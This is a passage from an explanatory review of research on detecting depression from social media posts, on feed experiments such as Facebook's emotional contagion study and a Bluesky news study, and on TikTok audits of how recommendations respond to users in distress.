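The classifier with the best cross-validation results was the worst at telling patients from healthy volunteers. Its AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing, because it usually gave the volunteers higher scores than the patients. The support organisation's followers probably included professionals, carers and campaigners, who write about mental health without being ill.

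The labels may not explain the whole drop. The proxy classifiers were trained on tweets, while 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The patient-trained classifier had the advantage of training data from the same study and mostly the same platform. The exact figures are also unreliable because the test included only 29 people, and they don't carry over directly to depression because schizophrenia is a different illness. Still, many depression classifiers use the same kinds of proxy labels, and a classifier can do well in cross-validation and still have this problem.

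### Topic mistaken for symptom

Ernala and colleagues examined errors that show how a classifier can learn to detect talk about an illness instead of the illness itself. One healthy volunteer had joked about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill". The classifier trained on the organisation's followers labelled this person as having schizophrenia because it gave large weights to words such as "mental" and "illness". It also treated swearing as a sign of health, so it missed a patient who swore a lot. Another classifier missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

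Using forum labels to detect depression carries a similar risk. Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, a study of Bluesky users, used existing classifiers that had learned to tell posts in r/depression and similar forums from other posts with about 90% accuracy. That figure measures how well the classifiers recognise the kind of post people write in such forums, not how accurately they identify writers who are depressed.

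Even when a doctor has diagnosed depression, its link with the words in a person's posts can have several explanations. In the study by Eichstaedt and colleagues, a topic with the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery" had a slightly stronger link with later depression than the use of "I" did. People with depression may have more physical complaints, but physical illness can also make people depressed, or bring them to a doctor who then notices their depression.

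Whether someone's language shows signs of depression also depends on what they write about. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* (August 2026) reports that language was associated with depressive symptoms in people's stories about bad experiences but not in their stories about good ones. A depressed person who posts only about holidays may therefore show no signs of it in their language.

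### Differences by race, language and platform

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in both groups. White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I" more, but Black participants' use of "I" did not vary with their scores. The researchers also trained separate classifiers on each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores.

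| Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black users did not help, so the result does not come from having too few of them in the training data, which is a common reason classifiers do badly on a group. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in features the study did not examine, such as tone of voice.

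De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the setting may be responsible, since Facebook posts are public and people who face racism may keep talk of mental illness for private conversations. De Freitas adds that newer language models might detect signs that BERT missed, and that Black Americans differ a great deal from one another.

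About 70% of the patients in Eichstaedt and colleagues' earlier Facebook study were Black, yet "I" was one of the strongest signals of depression, even after the researchers adjusted for race. The two studies used different labels and recruited people in different ways, so the lack of a link between "I" and depression in the later study may not hold for Black users in general.

Fisher and colleagues found that classifiers averaged 77% accuracy for English, 81% for Chinese and 82% for other languages. Language did not significantly predict accuracy in a further analysis, and the differences may come from the kinds of text and people in each study. A classifier that works in one language still needs testing in another.

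Behavioural signals may not transfer between platforms. The depressed Twitter users in De Choudhury and colleagues' study posted less than others, but the Facebook patients who were later diagnosed wrote more, by a median of about 1,400 words a year. Night-time posting was more common among the depressed Twitter users, while posting times were almost no help in identifying depression among the Facebook patients. The samples also differed in other ways, so the platform may not be the cause of these differences.

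### People who fall silent

Depression can make people withdraw, and a classifier cannot score someone who has stopped writing. Eichstaedt and colleagues found 176 Facebook users with a recorded diagnosis of depression, but 62 of them (35%) had written fewer than 500 words before their diagnosis, including 49 who had written nothing. Some had joined Facebook only after it. A classifier that finds 70% of depressed people with enough text would find only about 45% of all depressed people in such a group.

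If depressed users stop posting, the measured rate of depression can also fall while the true rate rises. Suppose the true rate among 1,000 users rises from 10% to 12%, but a third of the depressed users stop posting. That leaves 80 depressed users and 880 others. The classifier from the base-rate example would flag 56 of the depressed users and 176 of the others. That is 232 of the 960 people still posting, or 24%, compared with 25% before the rise.

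*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that participants who are more depressed drop out of repeated PHQ-9 surveys earlier, which makes the remaining group seem to improve more than it did. It proposes estimating scores from the conversations people already have with mental health apps. This would require less effort from users, but it would still miss those who stop opening the app. Researchers studying social media posts should therefore report how many people in each group stopped posting, and check whether those people's earlier posts suggested depression.

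### Better labels and tests

Researchers have answered some of these criticisms by using better labels. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* describes classifiers trained on Facebook data from people with clinically confirmed diagnoses. The classifiers could identify people with mood disorders more than a year before their first psychiatric hospital stay. Ernala and colleagues' results also suggest that having clinicians check self-declared diagnoses helps, although the classifier trained on those checked diagnoses did no better than chance on patients.

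Researchers can also collect more informative text by asking people directly about their mood. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* contrasts answers to such questions with social media posts, which people write without being asked about their mood. Answers in people's own words give a language model much more relevant text to analyze. But collecting them requires people's cooperation, and posts appeal to researchers mainly because they don't require it.

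Changes within a person matter more than differences between people when studying the effects of feeds, although the topics someone writes about can change too. In *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, Seabrook, Kern and colleagues (2018) looked at changes from one status update to the next. Among just 29 Facebook users, those whose use of negative words fluctuated more had more severe depression. Fisher and colleagues warn that identifying who is depressed is a different task from tracking how someone changes, and may depend on different features of language. A classifier that can identify depressed people therefore still needs to be tested against repeated questionnaires from the same people before researchers use it to measure a feed's effects.

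### Consent and privacy

Many people refuse when researchers ask for permission to use their data. Emergency department staff approached 11,224 patients for the Facebook study, and 2,903 agreed to share their social media data and medical records. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so asking for consent can make a sample less representative. Once the classifier is built, however, researchers or companies can apply it to public posts by people who did not consent.

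Social media posts can also help predict conditions other than depression. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, the Facebook language of 999 consenting patients improved predictions for 18 of 21 groups of medical conditions, including diabetes. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that making such predictions could turn ordinary posts into protected health information. The same concern would apply to a recommender that used depression scores to choose posts. People who knew about the scoring might also change what they write, which would make the classifier less accurate.

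## Studies that link what people are shown to signs of depression in what they post

Researchers have also used people's posts to test whether a feed changes how its users feel. Facebook ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2012, before anyone had built a classifier to detect depression from posts. The largest study of news and depression signals dates from January 2026 and covers Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter.

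### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Emotional contagion means picking up other people's emotions, often without noticing. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a test of whether this happens online. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people, showing some fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones.

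The software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the relevant LIWC list. Each time a person opened the feed, the software left out each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID. Omitted posts stayed on the friend's own page and could appear the next time the person opened the feed. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so the group shown fewer positive posts and the group shown fewer negative posts each needed its own comparison group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random.

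The researchers then counted emotional words in what people wrote themselves. The table shows how much each kind of word's share of all words changed, in percentage points.

| Feed | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest of these changes was one fewer positive word in every thousand, and none was bigger than 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues point out that even a tiny effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That total doesn't mean that any one person felt noticeably worse.

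Kramer and colleagues also argue that people were not simply copying their friends' words, because those who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But a change of subject could produce the same pattern. If friends' complaints about a storm disappear from someone's feed, that person has less reason to mention the storm and may write about a nice dinner instead. The researchers did not ask participants how they felt. *Does counting emotion words on online social networks provide a window* disputes the assumption that emotional words in posts accurately reflect people's feelings, and comparisons of posts with mood questionnaires have mostly found low correlations.

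People also wrote 3.3% less when their feeds contained fewer positive posts and 0.3% less when they contained fewer negative ones, although there were about twice as many positive posts to leave out. In a feed of friends' updates, good news may therefore do more than bad news to keep people posting.

The experiment is now better known for the dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American federal rules on human research. But he expressed concern that the company's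 practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the article.

### The Bluesky news study

Pal and colleagues used an existing dataset that covers more than 80% of the accounts on Bluesky, which opened to the public in February 2024. They did not change anyone's feed. Bluesky users can add feeds that other people have built, and one of these, called News, collects headlines from verified news organisations.

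The "treatment" in this study was contact with the News feed. The data do not record what people read, so the researchers counted a user as exposed from the first time they bookmarked the feed, posted in it, or liked, reposted, quoted or commented on one of its posts. The comparison group consisted of people who used other feeds but had never done any of these things, though some of them may have read the News feed.

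The researchers split each exposed user's posts into before and after the date the user first interacted with the feed. The comparison users had no such date, so the researchers gave each one a placebo date, drawn at random from the exposed users' dates. Both groups' "after" periods therefore covered roughly the same months and world events.

The two groups were very different to begin with. Across the whole dataset, the 148,680 exposed users averaged 460 comments each, and the 2.2 million others averaged 49. Pal and colleagues therefore used propensity scores to compare only users who had looked alike beforehand.

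### Propensity scores and strata

A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person receives the treatment, given what researchers know about them beforehand. Here, the treatment was interacting with the News feed. A program estimated each user's score from 520 characteristics, or covariates, describing at least 30 days of their earlier activity. These included how often the user posted, how long they had been on Bluesky, their scores on five mental health classifiers, and their use of LIWC word categories and 500 common phrases.

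Few users match on all 520 characteristics, but many have similar scores. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a score of 0.35, and only Ana later uses the feed. The method treats this difference as chance, and uses what Ben writes afterwards to estimate what Ana would have written without the feed. This estimate is valid if the characteristics capture everything that affects both the choice of feed and the later posts. If Ana turned to the news because she had just lost her job, and her earlier posts don't reveal it, the method will count her distress as an effect of the feed.

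Pal and colleagues sorted users into ten bands of equal width, called strata, so Ana and Ben would both fall in the band from 0.3 to 0.4. They compared exposed and unexposed users within each band and averaged the results. Dropping three bands with too few people left 165,056 users. The methods section lists 83,711 of them in the exposed group and 81,345 in the comparison group, but the abstract reverses these numbers.

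Matching made the groups more alike on the covariates it included. The largest difference between the groups fell from 1.34 SD to 0.21 SD, and the number of covariates that differed by more than 0.15 SD fell from 16 to four.

### Results over two months

The researchers combined everything each person had written and scored it with classifiers trained on Reddit forums such as r/depression and r/lonely. The ratio in the table is the exposed group's average score divided by the comparison group's.

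| Signal in posts | Exposed | Comparison | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.51 | +0.86 SD |
| Anxiety | 0.55 | 0.41 | 1.36 | +0.47 SD |
| Stress | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.28 | +0.46 SD |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.16 | +0.22 SD |
| Loneliness | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.70 SD |

A ratio of 1.51 means that the average depression score was 51% higher, not that 51% more people were depressed. The gap of 0.86 SD is still surprisingly large, about twice the fall in positive feelings that Buchanan and colleagues measured immediately after people read or watched covid news.

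Signals of depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal ideation rose sharply just after the first interaction, then eased and levelled off at a higher level than in the comparison group. Signals of loneliness dropped immediately and kept falling for the two months the researchers tracked. Pal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which news strains people emotionally but gives them something to talk about together.

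They also found that each additional bookmarked feed was associated with a depression score 0.046 higher, compared with 0.003 for each comment and less for each quote, repost or like. They conclude that collecting feeds to read is worse for people than joining in.

This comparison is misleading because bookmarking a feed is like subscribing to it, while a comment is a single post. By the same estimates, someone who wrote 20 comments would have a score 0.06 higher, more than the figure for one bookmark. Bookmarking was also associated with fewer angry and negative words, more positive words and lower scores for suicidal ideation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes people depressed.

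### Testing the causal claim

The News feed shows the newest items first, and users choose to add it, so even if it did cause these differences, engagement-based ranking would not be responsible. The study is therefore about exposure to news, and switching a platform from engagement-based ranking to a chronological feed would not necessarily remove the effect.

There is also reason to doubt that the feed caused the whole difference. The exposed users became, or already were, much more active than the comparison users. They wrote 2.04 comments a day, compared with 0.28, and 0.78 quote posts, compared with 0.02. The listed covariates include how often people posted but not how often they commented or quoted, so the matched groups may have differed greatly in activity from the start.

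A difference in activity between the two groups matters because the classifiers scored all of a person's text at once. A longer text contains more phrases that could resemble those in a depression forum. It also repeats more words, and the groups differed most in repetition (0.99 SD).

The timing could also be explained more simply, because people often start following the news when something worrying happens. They may post about it for a few weeks and then lose interest, so their scores would jump at the first interaction and gradually decline even if the feed had no effect on them. A placebo date doesn't rule this out, because it falls in the same months but not at a time when the comparison user had any special reason to be upset.

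The most serious problem is that a classifier can score writing about grim news as a sign of depression. Suppose someone's posts about their own life score 0.4 and their posts about the news score 0.8. If news makes up a tenth of what they write, their average is 0.44. If it grows to half, their average rises to 0.60, which is 1.36 times as high, even though their posts about their own life still score 0.4.

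Other changes in the exposed users' language fit this explanation better than depression. Frequent use of first-person singular pronouns, such as "I", is a common sign of depression, but the exposed users used them slightly less than the comparison group (a ratio of 0.94) and used words such as "they" far more (1.91). Loneliness, which usually accompanies depression, fell. People who had started to discuss politics would show all of these changes. Some of the exposed users might also be depressed, but this can't be determined from their posts.

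Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not establish true causality and that they had no clinical measure. The study's original title included the words "Causal Effects", but a later paper by some of the same researchers cites it under a title without them.

### What changed when the researchers kept only English posts

The same team used the Bluesky data again in *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether people start to write like the feeds they use. This time they kept only English posts, a step they do not describe in the first study. They matched 66,113 News users with 74,850 others and found that the News users' posts were closer to posts in the feed in meaning (by 0.40 SD) and in style (by 0.27 SD).

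The filter may matter a great deal. In the first study, function words such as "the" and "of" made up 36% of the exposed users' words and 28% of the comparison users', a ratio of 1.28. Since these words have nothing to do with mood, the comparison group may have posted more links, hashtags or text in other languages, which would lower its percentage for nearly every English word list. Dividing the other ratios by 1.28 gives a rough correction.

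| Words | First study | Divided by 1.28 | English posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| "They" | 1.91 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| Positive emotion | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Negative emotion | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Anger | 1.63 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Sadness | 1.37 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

The corrected figures come close to those for English posts, which suggests that much of the original gap in emotional words came from the kind of text people posted. The increase in negative and angry words was still clear after the correction. The difference in sadness was no longer statistically significant, and the drop in "I" was much larger than it first appeared. The depression classifier was also trained on English posts, so the same problem could have distorted its scores, though it is hard to guess in which direction. The second study did not use that classifier.

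The study did include users of a science feed, who make a useful comparison. They too wrote "I" less often (by 16%), but their negative words rose by only 11%, and anger and sadness did not change significantly. The emotional tone of people's posts seems to depend on the subject of the feed they follow. Running the five mental health classifiers on the science users would be an easy further test. If their depression scores were also about 50% higher than those of matched users, bad news would be a very unlikely explanation.

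### Other studies of exposure and posts

*Secondhand Stress* (Duddu, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing people in the same Reddit forums. The researchers followed applicants to graduate and business schools over three admissions cycles. They compared applicants who commented on posts about rejection, money worries or other distress between September and November with those who commented only on other posts. They used the same kind of classifiers and matching, but also adjusted for each person's earlier score. They measured the outcome from December to May, which excluded most replies to the distressing posts.

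People who had commented on distress had higher depression scores, by 0.27 SD in the business school forum and 0.14 SD in the other forum. These gaps are a third and a sixth the size of the gap on Bluesky. None of the five LIWC emotion categories, including sadness, differed significantly. The people with higher scores had again written more comments and repeated more words, and Duddu and colleagues say that the amount of text may have influenced the classifier.

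Selection is also likely here, since an applicant who fears rejection has more reason to answer someone who has just been rejected. Adjusting for earlier scores only partly corrects for this, because users needed just one earlier post or comment to be included. People who later replied to the exposed users showed no significant change on any measure, so there was no sign of distress spreading further through the forums.

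Users of the social network Vent label each of their posts with a feeling such as "lonely" or "excited", so researchers don't need to infer emotions from words. In *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026) analysed about a million posts, along with what the accounts each user followed had posted in the three hours before. Every category of emotion was more common than usual in those earlier posts when the user went on to post in the same category. The increase was largest for a category of hopeful and determined feelings, which was 1.6 times as common as usual.

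"Usual" here meant the average across all users, which weakens the result. A cheerful person who follows cheerful friends would appear to catch their mood even if the friends had no influence. Comparing the same person's feed before their happy posts and before their sad ones would remove this problem. Takahashi and Tsugawa also name shared events as a possible explanation. They know only what users could have seen, not what users did see.

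The best evidence that a feed changes what people write is the randomised experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which hiding toxic posts made participants' own posts less toxic. But people write fewer rude replies when they see less that provokes them, so milder language need not mean a better mood. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's later trial measured symptoms of depression and anxiety with the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 instead of analysing posts, and found that hiding toxic content made symptoms slightly worse. The two trials involved different people and somewhat different platforms, but together they give reason not to treat the tone of someone's posts as a measure of their mental health.

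### A design that separates distress from topic

To find out whether news makes people depressed or just changes what they write about, researchers would need to combine parts of these studies. They could assign people to groups at random and use a browser extension to change their feeds and record what each person saw. One group might get added grim news, another an equal amount of added neutral news, and a third their usual feed. Everyone would agree to share their posts and would complete the PHQ-8 at the start and every few weeks after that.

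The researchers would then score posts about the news separately from other posts, using the same number of words from each person. The two explanations imply different results for the group that saw grim news.

| Measure | News causes distress | News only changes the topic |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 score | Rises | Stays the same |
| Depression signals in posts about news | Rise | May rise |
| Depression signals in other posts | Probably rise | Stay the same |

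The PHQ-8 would be the main test, since distressed people may stop posting about themselves. The neutral-news group would show how much of any change came from following the news at all. To study ranking as well, the researchers could give two more groups the same pool of news posts, ranked by predicted engagement for one group and newest first for the other.

Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. The two trials that hid toxic posts were smaller, analysing 742 and 664 people in total. Adjusting for each person's starting score would reduce the number needed, and even without that adjustment the trial would be far smaller than the Bluesky study of 165,056 users.

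## How feeds respond to users who show distress

A feed can respond to a user's distress even if the user never posts. People who feel low may pause longer on sad videos, and the app logs those pauses like any others. Most research on how feeds respond concerns TikTok. Some researchers run scripted artificial accounts (sock-puppet audits), while others interview real users or collect their viewing records.

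### Learning from watch time

A ranker can use other people's viewing histories to link videos on any subject, so it can recommend sad videos without having a category for sadness. Suppose 5% of all users who see a video about loneliness watch it to the end, but the figure is 30% among those who have finished a certain video about a break-up. When a new user finishes the break-up video, the ranker can raise its estimate of the chance that they will finish the loneliness video from 5% to about 30%, which moves that video up their feed.

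Like other engagement data, a record that someone paused on a video doesn't show why they paused. A person who stops at a video about self-harm out of shock or worry for a friend may therefore get more such videos, just like someone who shares the feelings it describes.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether TikTok's feed responds to sadness itself. The software scrolled through the feed on a phone, estimated each video's topic and tone from its text and speech, and liked the videos that matched a target. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as an account that only scrolled. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no visible difference, but liking sad videos about mental health doubled, and eventually tripled, the number of such videos.

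Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok personalises by topic rather than tone. If so, a feed would show more sad videos mainly when the user is interested in a topic that tends to have them. However, an account that liked only sad cat videos received about 2.2 times as many sad videos overall as the account that only scrolled, which complicates this explanation. Each test was a single run of roughly 150 videos, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

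### An audit with 30 TikTok accounts

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) examined whether TikTok treats people who ask for help differently from people who express distress. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 30 new accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026.

On the first day, half of the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". After each search, each account watched seven videos for 10 to 15 seconds apiece. The accounts then scrolled through 40 videos a day in TikTok's main feed, For You, and never searched again.

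Ten accounts followed each of three viewing patterns. Engaged accounts watched every video for about seven seconds while a language model judged from a screenshot whether it concerned mental health. They watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. Avoidant accounts did the opposite, and passive accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds. No account liked a video or followed anyone, so after the first day the accounts differed only in how long they watched.

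The accounts saw 8,727 videos in total. The table shows the average share that the software put in each category.

| Viewing pattern | Opening search | About mental health | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Engaged | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Passive | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Passive | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Avoidant | Help | 11% | 9% |

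All the groups received similar amounts of mental health content on the first day. The amount then dropped sharply and stayed low for the passive and avoidant accounts, while for the engaged accounts it rose for several days before levelling off.

The opening search had little effect on the amount of mental health content but changed the mix. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, though they still received some of both. Among engaged accounts that had expressed distress, potentially harmful videos outnumbered supportive ones. Jamie and colleagues suggest that the ranker represents both kinds of search as similar interests.

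The broad label "potentially harmful" covers misinformation, unfounded self-diagnosis, content that encourages self-harm, and "toxic positivity", which means dismissing someone's distress with insistent cheerfulness. Self-diagnosis and toxic positivity were the most common types, and content about suicide and self-harm was somewhat rarer.

### Labelling errors and a missing comparison

To check the software's labels, a person classified a random sample of 100 videos. The researchers measured agreement with F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged videos that belong in the category) with recall (the share of videos in the category that the software flags). The F1 score was 77% for mental health content, 65% for potentially harmful content and 64% for supportive content.

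For mental health content, recall was 100% but precision was only 63%, so more than a third of the flagged videos were about something else. This matters most for the accounts that saw the least mental health content. The software flagged 25.2% of all videos. If 63% of those flags were right, about 16% of all videos were really about mental health and about 9% were false alarms. The software therefore wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the videos on other subjects. If that error rate was the same in every feed, the true share can be estimated as:

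true share = (flagged share − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11)

This gives about 39% for the engaged accounts, 6–10% for the passive ones and 0–2% for the avoidant ones. These estimates are rough because they depend on a check of only 100 videos. They strengthen the finding that the feed follows watch time, but cast doubt on the claim that mental health content persists when a user avoids it.

Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. But every account made a search, so the audit can't show how much mental health content TikTok would have shown a new user who didn't search for anything.

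The article's appendix gives a much higher figure for harmful content, about 42% of the For You feed for engaged accounts. This is inconsistent with the table. Sessions averaged 42 videos, about 40 of them from the feed. If 18% of the 42 were potentially harmful, that is 7.5 videos, or at most 19% of the feed. The higher figure may be for all sensitive content, which reached about 42% on the last day.

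### How quickly feeds adapt

Feeds adapt quickly to harmless interests too. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran accounts that rewatched and liked videos about gaming or food and followed their creators. Matching videos became markedly more common after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food, or about 33 and 70 minutes of viewing at 30 seconds a video. Over the whole experiment, gaming made up 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts, and food made up 52% of those shown to the food accounts.

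Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used TikTok's mobile app in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, while many earlier audits used the website. Their accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. Cooking made up 44.5% of the videos in the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

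These shares are close to the 45% that Jamie and colleagues found for mental health. The two audits used different scripts and classifiers, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But the comparison provides no evidence that TikTok holds back mental health videos from people who keep watching them, or that it promotes them more than cookery videos.

### Skipping videos and pressing "Not interested"

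Users can try to get rid of a topic by skipping its videos or by marking them "Not interested". To compare the two, Kaplan and colleagues copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that pressed "Not interested", they made up 4.75%, about as much as for a new user. These accounts had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button appears to have outweighed the watch time.

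The researchers ran 15 further tests, five for each topic. In ten tests, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did, and there was no clear difference in the other five. However, users may not find the button because it appears only when they open the share menu or press and hold the video.

Some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. The researchers counted a "relapse" if such an account afterwards received significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting it.

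| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The tests did not include mental health content, and the differences between topics mean that its relapse rate could be higher or lower than those measured. If it behaves like the tested topics, someone who has cleared it from their feed could bring it back by watching a few such videos on a bad evening. The button would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

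### Why audit results may not last

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of earlier audits in January and February 2025 and got different results. The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most and that watching a video had about as much effect as liking it. In the new tests, watching had the strongest effect, especially when an account played a video several times.

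TikTok may have changed its ranker, but there are other possible explanations. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website, so the ranker may never have received these signals. The earlier work also had faults. In some of its tests, for example, accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos.

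The choice of measure also mattered. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries by the hashtags on their videos. Feeds in most of the other countries looked almost entirely different from American ones when measured by the proportion of hashtags two videos shared, but fairly similar when videos counted as matching if they had a single hashtag in common.

Repeating the audits took about nine months of work in total, partly because the original code was incomplete or unavailable. TikTok banned five of the accounts near the end of the tests and 15 more afterwards. The repeat audits reproduced one earlier result. About 36% of the videos matched an account's interests, within the 30–50% a previous audit had reported.

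An audit therefore measures how one version of the platform responds to one script. Several teams using different methods and topics have found that feeds adapt to users' behaviour, so that finding is fairly reliable. The exact percentages are much less reliable, and the 45% figure from January 2026 may already be out of date.

### The amplification paradox

A scripted account may also see far more of a topic than a real person would. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines why audits suggest that recommendations lead towards extreme content, while records of real users suggest that most people who watch it arrive by other routes.

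They explain the paradox with a simulation in which users choose what to watch according to how much they value it. An account that accepts every recommendation is gradually shown more niche content. But most simulated users don't value that content and skip it, so the ranker learns to show them less of it. The audits and the user records can therefore both be accurate.

The accounts in the UCLA audit were much more persistent than most people. For a week, an engaged account spent an extra 25 seconds on every mental health video and skipped everything else. A real user might watch three such videos, get bored and switch to football videos. Kaplan and colleagues make a similar point about their own accounts, which kept to a single interest throughout.

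But the paradox may be weaker for people in distress. It depends on users skipping niche content because they don't value it, and someone who is depressed may find videos about depression unusually relevant. Scripted accounts could then overstate how much niche content the average user sees while being fairly realistic for a small group. Researchers need data from real people to find out how large that group is.

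### What young people describe

In 2025, researchers in the UK interviewed 27 people aged 14 to 19 about screenshots from their TikTok and Instagram recommendations. Participants described loops between their mood and their feed (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*). One 19-year-old said that when she felt low, she would hesitate over a few videos that matched her mood, and her feed would then spiral. Others said that arguing with a post or trying to support its author brought them more of the same. An 18-year-old said, "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it."

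*Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026), a second article about the same interviews, gives more detail on mental health content. Some participants found it comforting to see that other people felt as they did. One had found self-harm content validating at 13 but later came to see it as harmful, and it was still appearing years afterwards. Another enjoyed a supportive trend about recovery but pressed "Not interested" when the videos became more graphic.

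A 17-year-old said that people in a worse state of mind were more likely to interact with videos about self-harm or eating disorders, while someone happier might scroll past. This is the participants' account of selection, and some of them thought the videos then made them feel worse.

Participants found the controls slow and unreliable, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured a large effect from "Not interested". Both findings could be accurate. The scripted accounts rejected every video on a topic, which few people would do. Even a large reduction may also disappoint someone who wanted the topic gone. For example, a person who has stopped self-harming may find even one video a week about self-harm too many.

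The interviews show what such loops feel like but not how common they are. The participants volunteered, some of them through a mental health charity's network, and the researchers did not systematically record who had a history of mental illness. Participants also had to guess why a video had appeared. Someone in a low mood may notice sad videos more, even if the feed shows no more of them than before.

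Hedrih (2026) reports in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* that about one in three English secondary school pupils surveyed had come across self-harm content online in the past month. Most had never gone looking for it, and it typically appeared in their social media feeds.

This result suggests that recommendations reach many pupils who did not search for such content. One video in a month would be enough for a pupil to be counted, so the result does not show that a third of pupils have feeds full of it. It also does not show whether the ranker was responding to distress. A pupil might see such a video because they had lingered on similar ones, or because it was popular with people their age.

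Age settings may offer little protection. Jamie and colleagues cite an audit in which TikTok accounts registered to under-18s received harmful content at nearly the same rate as adult accounts.

### Eating disorder videos in real feeds

*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) collected a month of TikTok records from 42 people who reported a current diagnosis of an eating disorder, mostly anorexia. It used hashtags to identify videos that were about recovery or promoted eating disorders. On average, each participant received 5,871 videos, of which 139 were about recovery and 39 promoted eating disorders.

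People who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more harmful ones. The correlation was 0.91, and it was still 0.81 after the researchers accounted for the total number of videos each person received. A ranker that learns from shared audiences would produce this pattern, since people with eating disorders may watch both kinds. But the correlation does not show that recovery videos led to harmful ones. Some participants may have sought out both, and the researchers did not examine the order in which the videos appeared.

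The label "recovery" is also unreliable. Griffiths and colleagues examined 250 prominent TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and judged that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons. A ranker that perfectly separated the two kinds of hashtag would still recommend many of these posts.

On average, 3.3% of a participant's videos were about recovery and 1.2% promoted eating disorders. These figures exclude the quarter of identified videos that had both kinds of hashtag, which would bring the total to about 6%. That is far below the 45% mental health content in the UCLA audit, even though all these participants had a relevant illness. The two figures are not directly comparable, because eating disorders are a narrower topic than mental health and many relevant videos have no hashtag. Still, the amplification paradox would predict a gap in this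 direction.

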